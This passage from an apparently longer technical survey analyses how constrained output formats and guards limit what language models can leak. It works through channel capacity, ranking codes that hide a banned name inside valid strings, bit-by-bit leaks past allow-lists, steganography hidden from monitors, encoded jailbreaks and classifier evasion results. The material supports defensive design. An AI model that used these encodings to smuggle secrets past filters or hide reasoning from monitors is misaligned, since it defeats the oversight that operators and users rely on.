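The automaton's transition matrix A has a row and a column for each state. Each entry is the number of symbols that lead from the row's state to the column's state. Each entry of Aⁿ is the number of strings of length n that lead from the row's state to the column's state. For example, two strings lead from dry back to dry in two days: 00, which stays in dry, and 10, which goes through wet. To get the number of permitted strings of length n, the program adds up the entries of Aⁿ that are in the start state's row and an accepting state's column.

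| Matrix | dry to dry | dry to wet | wet to dry | wet to wet | Permitted schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A² | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| A³ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| A⁴ | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

The matrix counts paths through the automaton. In a deterministic automaton, each string has only one path, so the number of paths equals the number of strings. If the automaton were nondeterministic, the program would count some strings more than once because they have several paths.

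The matrix's eigenvalues determine how fast the number of schedules grows. An eigenvalue is a number λ such that multiplying some vector by A has the same effect as multiplying it by λ. For this matrix, the eigenvalues are the solutions of λ² − λ − 1 = 0, which are about 1.618 and −0.618. The number of permitted schedules for n days is

N(n) = 1.171 · 1.618ⁿ − 0.171 · (−0.618)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero, so each extra day multiplies the number of schedules by about 1.618. The capacity therefore grows by log₂ 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per day, compared with 1 bit per day without the watering rule. Short schedules have slightly more capacity per day. For example, there are 144 schedules for 10 days, which gives 0.72 bits per day.

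Shannon proved the general result while studying channels such as the telegraph, where dots, dashes and spaces take different amounts of time and one space may not follow another. He described such rules as a set of states, each permitting certain symbols, much like a deterministic automaton. The capacity is the logarithm of the largest solution of an equation based on these states. If every symbol takes the same time, this solution is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. Shannon calculated a capacity of 0.539 bits per unit of time for the telegraph, where a dot takes two units.

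The growth rate is useful for formats of unlimited length. If a format has a maximum length, its automaton has no loops and the growth rate doesn't measure how much information the format can carry, so the program has to count the strings of each length and add up the counts.

The program must also remove dead states. In the automaton that bans the name ACME, the dead state has an edge back to itself for every character. With the 95 printable ASCII characters, leaving this state in would make the largest eigenvalue 95, the same as with no ban. Removing the state lowers it to about 94.9999988. The ban hardly reduces the capacity, because only about one in 413,000 strings of 200 characters contains the name. A 200-character field loses less than 0.00001 of a bit out of 1,314.

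### Capacities of common formats

The last column of this table shows how many characters of text each format could encode if the sender used only 26 letters and a space and had to be able to send any sequence of them.

| Format | Permitted strings | Capacity in bits | Letters and spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One of three queue names | 3 | 1.6 | 0 |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 | 0 |
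| Ticket record | 27,000 | 14.7 | 3 |
| Date within a century | 36,525 | 15.2 | 3 |
| Sixteen digits | 10¹⁶ | 53.2 | 11 |
| Comment field (1 to 200 characters from a set of 68) | about 1.01 · 68²⁰⁰ | 1,218 | 256 |
| 200 printable ASCII characters | 95²⁰⁰ | 1,314 | 276 |

The comment field excludes 27 of the 95 printable characters, but its capacity is only 7% lower than with all 95.

A sender could fit longer messages into these formats by exploiting the patterns of English. Shannon points out that E is more common than Q, and TH more common than XP, so a good code can use fewer symbols for the common cases. If the sender and recipient have agreed on a list of eight whole messages, an answer with eight options can send any one of them, however long or important it is, because capacity limits only how many different messages a single answer can distinguish.

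Capacity also depends on which differences the recipient can see. JSON ignores spaces between the parts of a record, and a ticket record has eight places inside the braces where a space could go. If the automaton allows one optional space in each, the capacity rises by 8 bits, and allowing the two fields in either order adds another bit. The ticketing program would discard these differences, but a person reading the raw text could use them. An error message also counts as an outcome, so an assistant that can either name one of three queues or fail visibly can convey 2 bits instead of 1.6.

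If users can see the tokens as well as the text, the model can also encode information in how it splits a word. A small vocabulary that can spell "bananas" in twelve ways would add 3.6 bits to that word. Enforcing canonical tokenization removes this capacity.

### Ranking and unranking

To use a format's full capacity, the sender and the recipient need to match messages to permitted strings. They could list the eight watering schedules for four days, but not 10¹⁶ strings. Ranking replaces the list by calculating a string's position in the alphabetical order of all permitted strings, starting from 0. Unranking turns a position back into the string. Andrew Goldberg and Michael Sipser introduced ranking in 1985 as a way of compressing text, and gave an efficient method for any language that has a deterministic automaton.

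The method uses a table of how many ways there are to finish a string from each state:

| State | 0 days left | 1 day left | 2 days left | 3 days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| wet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In alphabetical order, the schedules for four days are 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 0101, 1000, 1001 and 1010. To rank 1001, a program reads it from left to right. Whenever it reads a 1, it adds the number of schedules that are the same up to that point but continue with a 0:

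1. The first digit is 1. Schedules that start with 0 leave the automaton in dry with three days left, so there are 5 of them.
2. The next two digits are 0, so the program adds nothing.
3. The last digit is 1. One schedule starts with 100 and ends with 0, so the program adds 1.

The rank is 5 + 1 = 6. To unrank 4, the program reverses the procedure:

1. Five schedules start with 0, and 4 is less than 5, so the first digit is 0.
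2. Three schedules start with 00. Since 4 is not less than 3, the second digit is 1, and the program subtracts 3, which leaves 1.
3. The third digit must be 0 because of the watering rule.
4. One schedule starts with 010 and ends with 0. Since 1 is not less than 1, the last digit is 1.

The result is 0101. A week has 34 possible schedules, enough to number the letters of the alphabet. With A as 0 and Z as 25, four weekly schedules can spell ACME:

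| Letter | Number | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0000000 |
| C | 2 | 0000010 |
| M | 12 | 0010101 |
| E | 4 | 0000101 |

All four schedules follow the watering rule, and no ban on ACME or any of its spellings would notice the name.

Cryptographers use ranking for legitimate purposes, such as encrypting the credit card numbers in a database so that each encrypted value is still a valid card number. Bellare, Rogaway and colleagues study a method that ranks the card number, encrypts the rank as another number in the same range and unranks the result (*Format-Preserving Encryption*, 2009). Dyer, Coull and colleagues turned arbitrary encrypted data into strings that match a chosen regular expression, which made six network inspection systems mislabel the traffic (*Protocol Misidentification Made Easy with Format-Transforming Encryption*, 2013).

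The ranking table takes little work to prepare. According to Dyer and colleagues, preparation time is proportional to the string length times the number of symbols times the number of states. For a 200-character field with a ban on ACME, that is 200 × 95 × 4 = 76,000 steps. The main obstacle is the size of the deterministic automaton, which is enormous for some regular expressions.

A format's capacity depends on how many strings it permits and hardly at all on what they look like. Ranking works equally well whether the strings resemble codes or ordinary language. Suppose a template for a weather report has sixteen gaps, and the author can fill each one with any of ten words. If every combination gives a different text, there are 10¹⁶ possible reports, as many as there are sequences of sixteen digits, so both formats can carry about 53 bits. Appearance can still affect how easily a model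 writes the strings and whether a reader suspects a code, which is more likely with the digits.

### Adding up bits over repeated queries

A user who can ask more than once can collect bits from many answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers an extreme case in which a filter permits only two outputs. If the user and the model agree that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, the user can ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time, each in a separate conversation. Two permitted outputs are therefore enough, in principle, to transmit a text of any length. A format carries no information only if it permits a single output.

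In ASCII with eight bits per character, the name ACME takes 32 yes-or-no answers. A text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000. Other formats need far fewer answers for the same text, even if the sender rounds each capacity down to whole bits:

| Format of each answer | Usable bits | Answers for 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 1 | 8,000 |
| One of eight options | 3 | 2,667 |
| Date within a century | 15 | 534 |
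| Sixteen digits | 53 | 151 |
| 200 printable ASCII characters | 1,313 | 7 |

A filter that checks one answer at a time cannot detect the message, because every answer is on the allow-list. Glukhov and colleagues note that a provider that approved every possible input and output in advance could in theory inspect all the combinations as well. In practice there are too many to inspect, since twenty answers, each one of three queue names, can form about 3.5 billion sequences.

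The bits matter only if the user learns something new from them. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs single letters. A user who already knows a text can ask for its letters and put them together, but learns nothing by doing so. In the bit-by-bit case, the user does not know the text, and the model's answers determine each bit.

### Why actual leaks may be smaller

Capacity is an upper limit, and Shannon stresses that a channel does not always reach it because the actual rate also depends on the source. If 80% of customers' emails concern billing and 10% each concern delivery and returns, a model that always chooses the right queue conveys 0.92 bits per email on average. The format could carry 1.58 bits if the model used the three queue names equally often as a code.

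The bit-by-bit argument assumes that the model can convert its intended answer into bits and pick out the right bit. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with this, but thought that models with better access to code tools would soon manage it. A code tool can do the conversion exactly, so the model only has to use the tool correctly.

Occasional mistakes slow the transfer but do not stop it. If the model gets each bit wrong 1% of the time, it has a 72% chance of getting all 32 bits of ACME right. Asking for each bit three times and taking the majority raises the chance to 99% but requires 96 answers. Even with an error rate of 10%, a yes-or-no answer has a capacity of about 0.53 bits, according to the standard formula for noisy channels. Repetition only helps if the mistakes are random. If the model always miscalculates the same bit, asking again gives the same wrong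 answer.

A user who collects the bits over separate conversations also needs them all to come from the same text. This can work when the model recalls a fixed fact, but a model that composes a new paragraph each time may produce a different text in every conversation, and the combined bits would then be nonsense. The user can reduce this problem with settings that make the model's output less random.

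The model must also use the code, but it may refuse or answer the question literally. The user normally has to explain the code in the prompt, where the provider can look for it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their worst case depends on weak checks of the input.

Finally, the recipient has to see the answers and know the code. A customer who hides instructions in an email might get the support assistant to use queue names as a code, but only the ticketing program receives the names. The customer would learn something only if the choice of queue had a visible effect, such as changing which department replies.

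### How well models write in simple encodings

Early models were poor at even simple codes. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) tested models on encoding a message and then decoding it. GPT-4 recovered the original 92% of the time with Base64 and 54% with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places in the alphabet.

*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could decode harmless encrypted texts. The models could decode only methods that were common in their training data. They had trouble with Bacon's cipher, which replaces each letter with five symbols drawn from a set of two. The cipher is simple but rare in training data, and it made the texts almost eight times as long in tokens. This suggests that the models would also have had trouble spelling out a message in yes-or-no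 answers, although the test covered decoding rather than writing.

It is harder for a language model to reason in a code than to encode an answer it has already worked out. In *All Code, No Thought* (ICLR 2026), researchers trained and prompted up to ten models to reason in 28 ciphers, and found that the models' accuracy on mathematics problems could drop significantly. This limits a model that has to do all its reasoning inside the permitted format, but many systems let the model reason freely first and apply the format only to the final answer.

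Another ICLR paper, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether models could hide short messages in ordinary text without a monitor noticing. The models failed under standard conditions but could succeed when they could write notes that the monitor did not see and agree on a code beforehand. A user who sends instructions for a code provides that agreement, and the model can use its reasoning as private notes if no one monitors it.

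Newer models are much better at working with ciphers. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) presents a benchmark of 191 tasks on breaking ciphers and other cryptographic methods. Five models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, broke between 65% and 86% of the methods with known practical weaknesses. Breaking a cipher is a different skill from writing in one, so the benchmark does not measure how reliably these models encode messages. But the results make the failures of 2024 and 2025 a poor basis for security. A designer should assume that a current model can use a simple code with few mistakes, especially if it can run programs.

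### Setting a budget in bits

A designer can limit how much information each answer carries and how many answers each user receives. If a format has N permitted strings, k answers can form at most Nᵏ sequences, so together they carry at most k · log₂ N bits. This limit holds even if the user chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

Suppose the support assistant can read a gift voucher code of sixteen random digits that it must not reveal, and a user can get only yes-or-no answers from it. Before asking anything, the user has a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of guessing the code. Each bit can at most double that chance:

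| Yes-or-no answers | Best possible chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 40 | about 1 in 9,100 |
| 54 | certain |

A limit of 20 answers in total would protect the code well, but a limit of 20 per day would let the user get the whole code on the third day. One person may open several accounts, and different users can share what they learn, so the company should also limit the total number of answers that could reveal a particular secret, whoever asks.

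Capacity doesn't take into account what the answers are about. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a more specific measure. It starts with a question whose answer the provider wants to withhold, and looks at how confident the user is in each forbidden answer before and after the conversation. If h is the conversation, the leakage is

Σₐ p(a | h) · log₂( p(a | h) / p(a) )

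where the sum covers only the forbidden answers a. If there is one such answer and the user's confidence in it rises from 25% to 50%, the leakage is 0.5 · log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. A user who becomes confident in a harmless answer adds nothing to the sum.

The provider then caps the average leakage of a single answer at ε, even for the most damaging question and the best-informed user it wants to guard against. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the answers to k questions fixed in advance leak at most k · ε plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. This term is zero in some cases, for example when the model's answers follow deterministically from a single true fact.

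One proposed way to enforce a limit on how much an answer can leak is to replace the model's answer with an empty one at random. If the worst question could leak 1 bit and the limit is 0.1 bits, the user would receive the real answer only 10% of the time. This would apply to honest questions too, so the model would lose 90% of its usefulness wherever the provider used the method. The provider also has to know how much the worst question could leak, which is hard to estimate for open conversation. Counting the strings a format permits is much easier, but it treats every bit the format can carry as if it could be part of the secret.

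The company can often reduce the capacity without making the assistant much less useful. If the ticketing program already knows the ticket number, it can fill that in and let the assistant choose only the queue, which reduces the record's capacity from 14.7 bits to 1.6. Replacing a free-text reply of 200 characters with a choice of eight prepared replies reduces the reply's capacity from 1,314 bits to 3. The company should also allow only one spacing and one order for the fields, and include any error messages that users can see when it calculates the capacity.

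A budget in bits works best for long secrets. It cannot hide whether a voucher has been used, because one yes-or-no answer can reveal that. The company would have to keep this information from the assistant. A budget is also impractical for the chat window, where one 200-character reply can carry as much information as 1,314 yes-or-no answers.

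## What a check on form can and cannot decide about meaning

The company would like its chat assistant to discuss only billing, delivery and returns. A programmer might try to enforce this with a pattern that requires every reply to contain a suitable word:

`.*(invoice|refund|parcel|deliver|return).*`

| Reply | On topic? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Your parcel will arrive on Friday. | yes | yes |
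| We charged your card twice and have sent the money back. | yes | no |
| Halley's Comet will return in 2061. | no | yes |

The pattern rejects an ordinary answer about billing and accepts a sentence about astronomy. Fixing one error tends to cause another. Adding "charge" to the list would let the billing answer through, but also "The cavalry will charge at dawn." An automaton can take some context into account, for example by ignoring "return" when the next word is "in". That change excludes the astronomy sentence, but it also excludes "You can make a return in any of our shops."

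Deny-lists of topics have the same difficulty. *FLAME* (2025) describes a moderation system that reduces each word to its dictionary form and blocks a message if any group of one to three neighbouring words is on a list. A single entry catches both "hurts" and "hurting", but the system cannot recognise a banned topic expressed in unlisted words.

The usual alternative is a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes one used by Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which estimates the probability that a prompt is off topic. The owner of each application chooses the threshold probability for refusing a prompt, usually between 0.4 and 0.6. A lower threshold catches more off-topic prompts but also refuses more legitimate ones.

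In principle, a perfect automaton for the topic rule exists. If replies have at most 200 printable ASCII characters, there are about 10³⁹⁵ possible replies, and every finite set of strings is a regular language. If the company's managers could agree on a verdict for each reply, some automaton would accept exactly the replies they approved. But nobody could go through all the replies, so a usable guard needs a method for computing the verdict, and for some policies no such method exists.

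### Policies that an algorithm can decide

Amer and colleagues define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. An exact guard blocks all of them and passes everything else. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether any given string is forbidden. Amer and colleagues prove that for a model able to produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

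One direction is simple, since the guard can run the deciding algorithm. For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard, which may look at the prompt as well as the output. This procedure then decides whether any string w is forbidden:

1. Go through all prompts and all random choices of the model in a fixed order until the model produces w. The search must end, because the model can produce every string.
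2. Ask the guard whether it would block w as a response to that prompt.
3. Report the guard's answer, which is correct because the guard is exact.

If a policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could store the corrections in a list, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A guard that never lets a forbidden output through must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

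A finite automaton can enforce a ban on phrases if the phrases form a regular language, because the set of texts that contain one of them is then also regular. The automaton needs to read each text only once.

A check on a program's text generally can't decide exactly whether the program obeys a policy on what it does. Suppose the assistant also writes small scripts for customers, and the company forbids scripts that ever print "ACME". Searching the script for the name would miss a script that joins "AC" and "ME". No other check can be exact either. For any program e, there is a script that runs e without printing anything and then prints "ACME". This script prints the name if and only if e finishes. An exact check could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. The argument requires only that the model can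 write every script of this form, not every possible string.

Henry Rice generalised the argument in 1953 to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. Amer and colleagues adapt his theorem to the actions a program performs while it runs, since a program can do damage without ever returning a result. The boundary between decidable and undecidable policies can depend on small details:

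| The policy forbids | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| texts that contain a listed phrase | yes | an automaton can find the phrase |
| false statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers | no | it follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| false statements about addition alone | yes | an algorithm for checking them exists |
| scripts that ever print "ACME" | no | deciding this would solve Turing's problem |
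| scripts that print "ACME" within their first million steps | yes | the guard can run the script for a million steps |

Restricting the format of scripts helps only if it limits what the scripts can compute. Enforcing correct syntax doesn't do this, so the policy remains undecidable. The policy becomes decidable if the scripts are restricted to a language in which every script finishes within a number of steps that the guard can calculate from the script's text.

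The company can also check what the script does instead of checking its text. If the company runs the scripts on its own servers, the four-state automaton for the ban on ACME can read the characters a script is about to print and stop the script before it prints the final E. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact even where no check of the script's text can be. The monitor must be able to see and stop every action, so it doesn't help when a customer runs the script on their own computer.

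The theorem doesn't settle whether "off topic" is decidable, because nobody has defined the set of off-topic replies. The company could define it as every reply to which a certain classifier assigns a probability above 0.5. That would make the policy decidable, with the classifier as its exact guard, but the definition might not match what the company meant.

Definitions of harmful text vary widely. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three guard models on 257,210 sentences that had passed every filter in an audit of training data. One guard flagged 3,921 sentences as unsafe and another flagged 10,800. Part of the gap arises because the guards cover different categories. Llama Guard's flags, for instance, were mostly for intellectual property and privacy.

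### Meaning that survives re-encoding

The company wants to keep customers from learning the name ACME from the assistant, so keeping those four letters out of replies is not enough, because a customer can also learn the name from a coded reply. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues turned this into a requirement that if a text is forbidden and the recipient knows how to reverse a code, the coded version of the text must be forbidden too. They assume that the model can follow instructions to apply the code to its own answer, and that the guard checks only the output and has no information about which code the recipient has. They prove that under these conditions, the only policies that meet the requirement are to permit every output or none.

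Suppose the assistant can reply "ACME", "tick", "milk" or "rain", and the company forbids only "ACME". A customer may have a code that swaps "ACME" and "tick" and leaves the other words alone. To this customer, "tick" means "ACME", so the company must forbid "tick" too. Other customers may have codes that swap "ACME" with "milk" or with "rain", so the company ends up forbidding all four words. Its only other consistent choice is to forbid nothing. The published proof matches equally large groups of forbidden and permitted strings, but a single pair is enough to produce the contradiction.

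In this example, however, a customer whose code swaps "ACME" and "tick" must already know the name, so the reply reveals at most that the assistant meant ACME. In *Position*, the published version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that real attackers usually don't know the permitted outputs in advance and would use a general code, such as encryption.

General codes often produce strange text. If the assistant replaces every letter with the next one in the alphabet, "Please contact ACME" becomes "Qmfbtf dpoubdu BDNF", which a guard can reject without knowing what it means. But ranking, the numbering method from the previous section, can turn any message into strings that a given automaton permits, and the customer doesn't need to know the message beforehand. So if a format has enough capacity, the theorem's conclusion holds for a practical code.

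The theorem's assumption about the model's abilities holds for a model with a code tool. The assumption that the guard sees only the output is a bigger limitation. Glukhov and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover a guard that also reads the prompt, which may explain the encoding. However, the explanation may be a program, and no algorithm can predict what every program will do.

### Why the two results agree

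The two papers seem to contradict each other on outputs of limited length. Amer and colleagues show that an exact guard always exists for such outputs, because a finite set of forbidden strings is decidable, but Glukhov and colleagues prove their impossibility result for the same outputs.

The difference lies in the policies. For Amer and colleagues, a policy is a fixed set of strings. If the company forbids texts that contain "ACME", an exact guard blocks those texts and passes "tick". Under the policy of Glukhov and colleagues, whether "tick" is allowed depends on who receives it. The same reply may reach one customer who has a code and another who doesn't. The guard can't tell from the text which customer will receive it, so a faster computer or a better algorithm would not help.

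If the company learns which code a customer uses, the set of forbidden strings is fixed again, and a guard can block exactly that set. For many known decoders, a finite automaton can block every encoded spelling of a name.

Amer and colleagues caution that although an exact guard exists for each length limit, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every limit if the unrestricted policy is undecidable. The company would know that a perfect guard exists for 200 characters but have no general way to find it.

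### What worst cases leave out

These theorems concern perfect guards, and a guard can be useful without being perfect. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not be able to reliably find or exploit the undecidable cases. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that never passes a forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one.

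Suppose 10,000 different replies make up 99% of what the assistant writes. The company could have its staff review these replies and let the guard pass only the ones they approve. This guard never passes a forbidden reply, and it blocks a permitted one at most 1% of the time. Such an allow-list works if the assistant repeats itself a lot, but for free prose the list might have to be impossibly long.

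A low error rate in ordinary use says little about deliberate attacks, because an attacker looks for the cases the guard gets wrong. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound for the expected loss per use:

expected loss ≥ α · σ · λ

Here α is the share of uses by attackers, σ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. With invented numbers, if one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, attackers succeed 20% of the time, and each success costs the company at least €500, the company loses at least 10 cents per use on average, or €100,000 per million uses. The error rate for ordinary customers does not appear in the formula, so lowering it would not reduce this loss.

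For policies about meaning, Amer and colleagues therefore recommend replacing "the system must never output X" with a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated kind of attacker. They also want the people who set a policy to examine what it blocks. For example, a security tool that withholds an unfamiliar method may also withhold what someone needs to recognise a vulnerability.

### The cost of filtering

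Even if an exact guard exists, it may take too long to run. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that run much faster than the model they protect. Its proofs use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed, large amount of computation to solve.

Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed such a puzzle in 1996. The solver starts with a number and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. In a small example with n = 77, a start of 2 and ten squarings, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16.

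The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11, which allows a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, the creator only needs the remainder of 1,024 divided by 60, which is 4, and 2⁴ is 16, the same answer as the ten squarings give. In a real puzzle, n is too large for anyone else to factor, so the solver must perform millions of squarings. More computers don't help because each squaring depends on the previous result.

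Ball and colleagues use these puzzles to hide an instruction in a prompt. They prove that for some models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish such a prompt from a harmless one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. An automaton does one table lookup per character or token, so it is one of these faster filters, as are most guard models.

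They also prove a result about output filters that holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. It applies when the harm depends on consequences that take far more computation to work out than the filter can perform. Their example is a complex business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain clients. The theorem does not apply when harm is easy to recognise in the text.

Ball and colleagues argue that an outside party who designs a filter without seeing a model's internals needs one that works for every model, so a single exception refutes a general guarantee. This is their reply to the objection that no developer would build a model that solves hidden puzzles and obeys them. Their earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), also cites a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed only theoretical until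 thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. These points are good reason to take the result seriously, but they do not show how often ordinary models behave this way.

The experiments in the 2026 paper are closer to practice. Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion parameters, missed 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts in plain text and 66% to 88% when the researchers encoded them. These rates come from one small, older filter, but they show that the gap in ability between filters and models matters even with simple codes, which take far less work to undo than a time-lock puzzle.

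### Constraints on what a program does

No check of program behaviour can be exact, but a decoder can enforce useful rules if it can also block some acceptable programs. Recent systems do this during generation, using a token mask that depends on the code's meaning as well as its form.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies constraints to syntax trees, which represent a program's structure. For each token the model might write next, the system computes the set of trees the finished program could still have. It then applies pruners, functions the developer writes to remove trees that break a rule. If no tree is left, the decoder rejects the token. The set of possible trees is often infinite, but the system can describe it in finite space by letting parts of the description refer back to the whole, much as a loop lets an automaton cover infinitely many strings.

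Their introductory example asks for a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After "1+2", the system rejects another plus sign because it would complete the even number 2. It permits another "2" because the model could continue to "1+221". A finite automaton could also enforce this rule, because a sum of odd numbers is even exactly when it has an even number of terms.

The more demanding applications require checks that an automaton cannot perform. One restricts the model to correctly typed code in part of TypeScript, which requires tracking every variable the program has declared. A check on strings can easily reject code too early here. Adding 1 to a piece of text may be an error, but `1 + myString` can still become `1 + myString.length`, which adds 1 to the text's length. Another application permits only programs that certain rewriting rules can show to be equivalent to a given program.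 In both cases, the models satisfied the constraints more often than with a syntax check alone.

Whether any acceptable completion exists is undecidable in general, even if the rule is easy to check on a finished program. The set the pruners keep may therefore only approximate the right one.

*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to rules that depend on a program's data. The system makes models write C programs that never divide by zero, use a variable before it has a value or follow a null pointer. Suppose the model is writing a function that divides 16 by `num`, a number supplied by another part of the program. If it writes the division without first ruling out zero, no later code can fix the error. The mask must therefore block the division until the code contains a test such as `if (num != 0)`.

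The system finds such errors by attaching rules to each piece of the grammar, such as requiring that a divisor be known not to be zero. It leaves holes for the parts the model has not written yet, then passes the resulting constraints to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy logical formulas. Maghera and colleagues prove that with an ideal solver, the decoder permits every safe program and no unsafe one, and they checked the core of the proof by computer.

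Real solvers sometimes can't find an answer. The decoder can then reject the token, which is safe but may block a good program, or carry on and check again later. By the theorem of Amer and colleagues, a guard that rejects every uncertain token must block infinitely many permitted programs. This usually does little harm for C code, because the model can add a test for zero and continue, but a customer who gets no answer to a legitimate question has no similar remedy.

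These systems depend on formal definitions of what a program means. No comparable definition exists for "about billing", so they cannot repair the topic pattern. They also don't prevent re-encoding. A program that never divides by zero can still print "ACME", and even a program equivalent to a given one may carry a message in its variable names.

### Classifiers and re-encoded text

Most providers use classifiers to judge ordinary prose by its meaning. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee to this approach. A guard model checks each claim, roughly a sentence, as the language model writes it. If the guard flags a claim, the decoder goes back to the end of the previous one and tries again. The method uses a sample of outputs to calculate an upper limit on the risk. For example, if the guard measures no risk in 1,000 outputs, the limit is 0.3% with 95% confidence.

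The limit applies to risk as measured by the guard model, so a coded message that the guard can't decode counts as safe. The limit also holds only if future prompts resemble those in the sample, and an attacker will look for prompts unlike them.

Classifiers may fail to read encoded text at all. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open guard models on harmful prompts in 19 encodings. Neither guard blocked more than 2% of the prompts written in genuine ciphers. The study tested guards on prompts, but a guard that checks outputs also has to read encoded text.

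A guard may miss harmful encoded text because it fails to detect the meaning, or it may detect the meaning and still label the text safe. To tell these failures apart, Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of harmful content in the guards' internal activations, using a simple statistical model trained on plain text. This initially seemed to work for 17 of the 19 encodings on one guard and 12 on the other. But harmful and harmless prompts differed in length, and correcting for this reduced the counts to 6 and 7. A stricter test reduced both to 4. For ciphers, the method could not show whether the guards had detected the meaning.

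It did give a result for text with invisible zero-width characters between the letters. In 8 of 100 prompts for one guard and 7 of 100 for the other, the harmful content could be detected in the guard's activations, but the guard passed the prompt. Training the guard to make better decisions could fix such errors, but if a guard never reads the content, the text must be decoded first. For outputs, an automaton can help by permitting only visible characters, so that the classifier never receives text encoded this way.

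Decoding or normalising text before classification helps with known encodings. *Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, converts look-alike letters and digits back to ordinary letters before classifying a text. When the researchers replaced letters with similar-looking digits, 7.1% of its verdicts changed without this step and 2.4% with it. They warn that the test is partly circular, because they reversed changes they had made themselves.

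*Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter that doesn't need to know the encoding. Tokenizers split encoded text into shorter tokens than they do ordinary text, so a low number of characters per token is a warning sign. This sign is absent when a message is hidden in the choice of ordinary words, as in the weather report with ten options for each gap.

Some coded outputs make sense only together with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presented Anthropic's earlier system, which used separate classifiers for prompts and outputs and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Its successor, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reads the output together with the prompt. They call this an exchange classifier. Testers tried to get detailed answers to a set of eight forbidden questions, and the researchers counted the attacks that succeeded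 on more than five:

| System | Attempts | Successful attacks | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 |

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the comparison is uncertain because there were only 15 successes in total. If both systems were equally strong, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of those successes about a quarter of the time by chance. The two-stage version had almost the same rate in a larger test, which makes a real improvement more likely, although the researchers had changed the questions and the testers' rewards.

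Encoding also made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions in plain text, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. Cunningham and colleagues do not rely on this drop in accuracy for protection, because the large difference between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

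Running a capable classifier on whole conversations takes a lot of compute. In the two-stage version, a classifier that needs less compute checks all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more capable one. The final system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the language model has already computed. Because the probe uses the model's internals, the theorems of Ball and colleagues on external filters do not apply to it.

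The final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert testers outside the main programme had found such general attacks on the earlier two-stage version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

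## What happens to refusals when the output format is forced

Classifiers check a model from outside, and developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests. It normally refuses in prose, with a sentence that begins "I'm sorry" or something similar. If the required format doesn't allow such a sentence, the token mask blocks the refusal like any other invalid text.

### Refusals outside the accepted language

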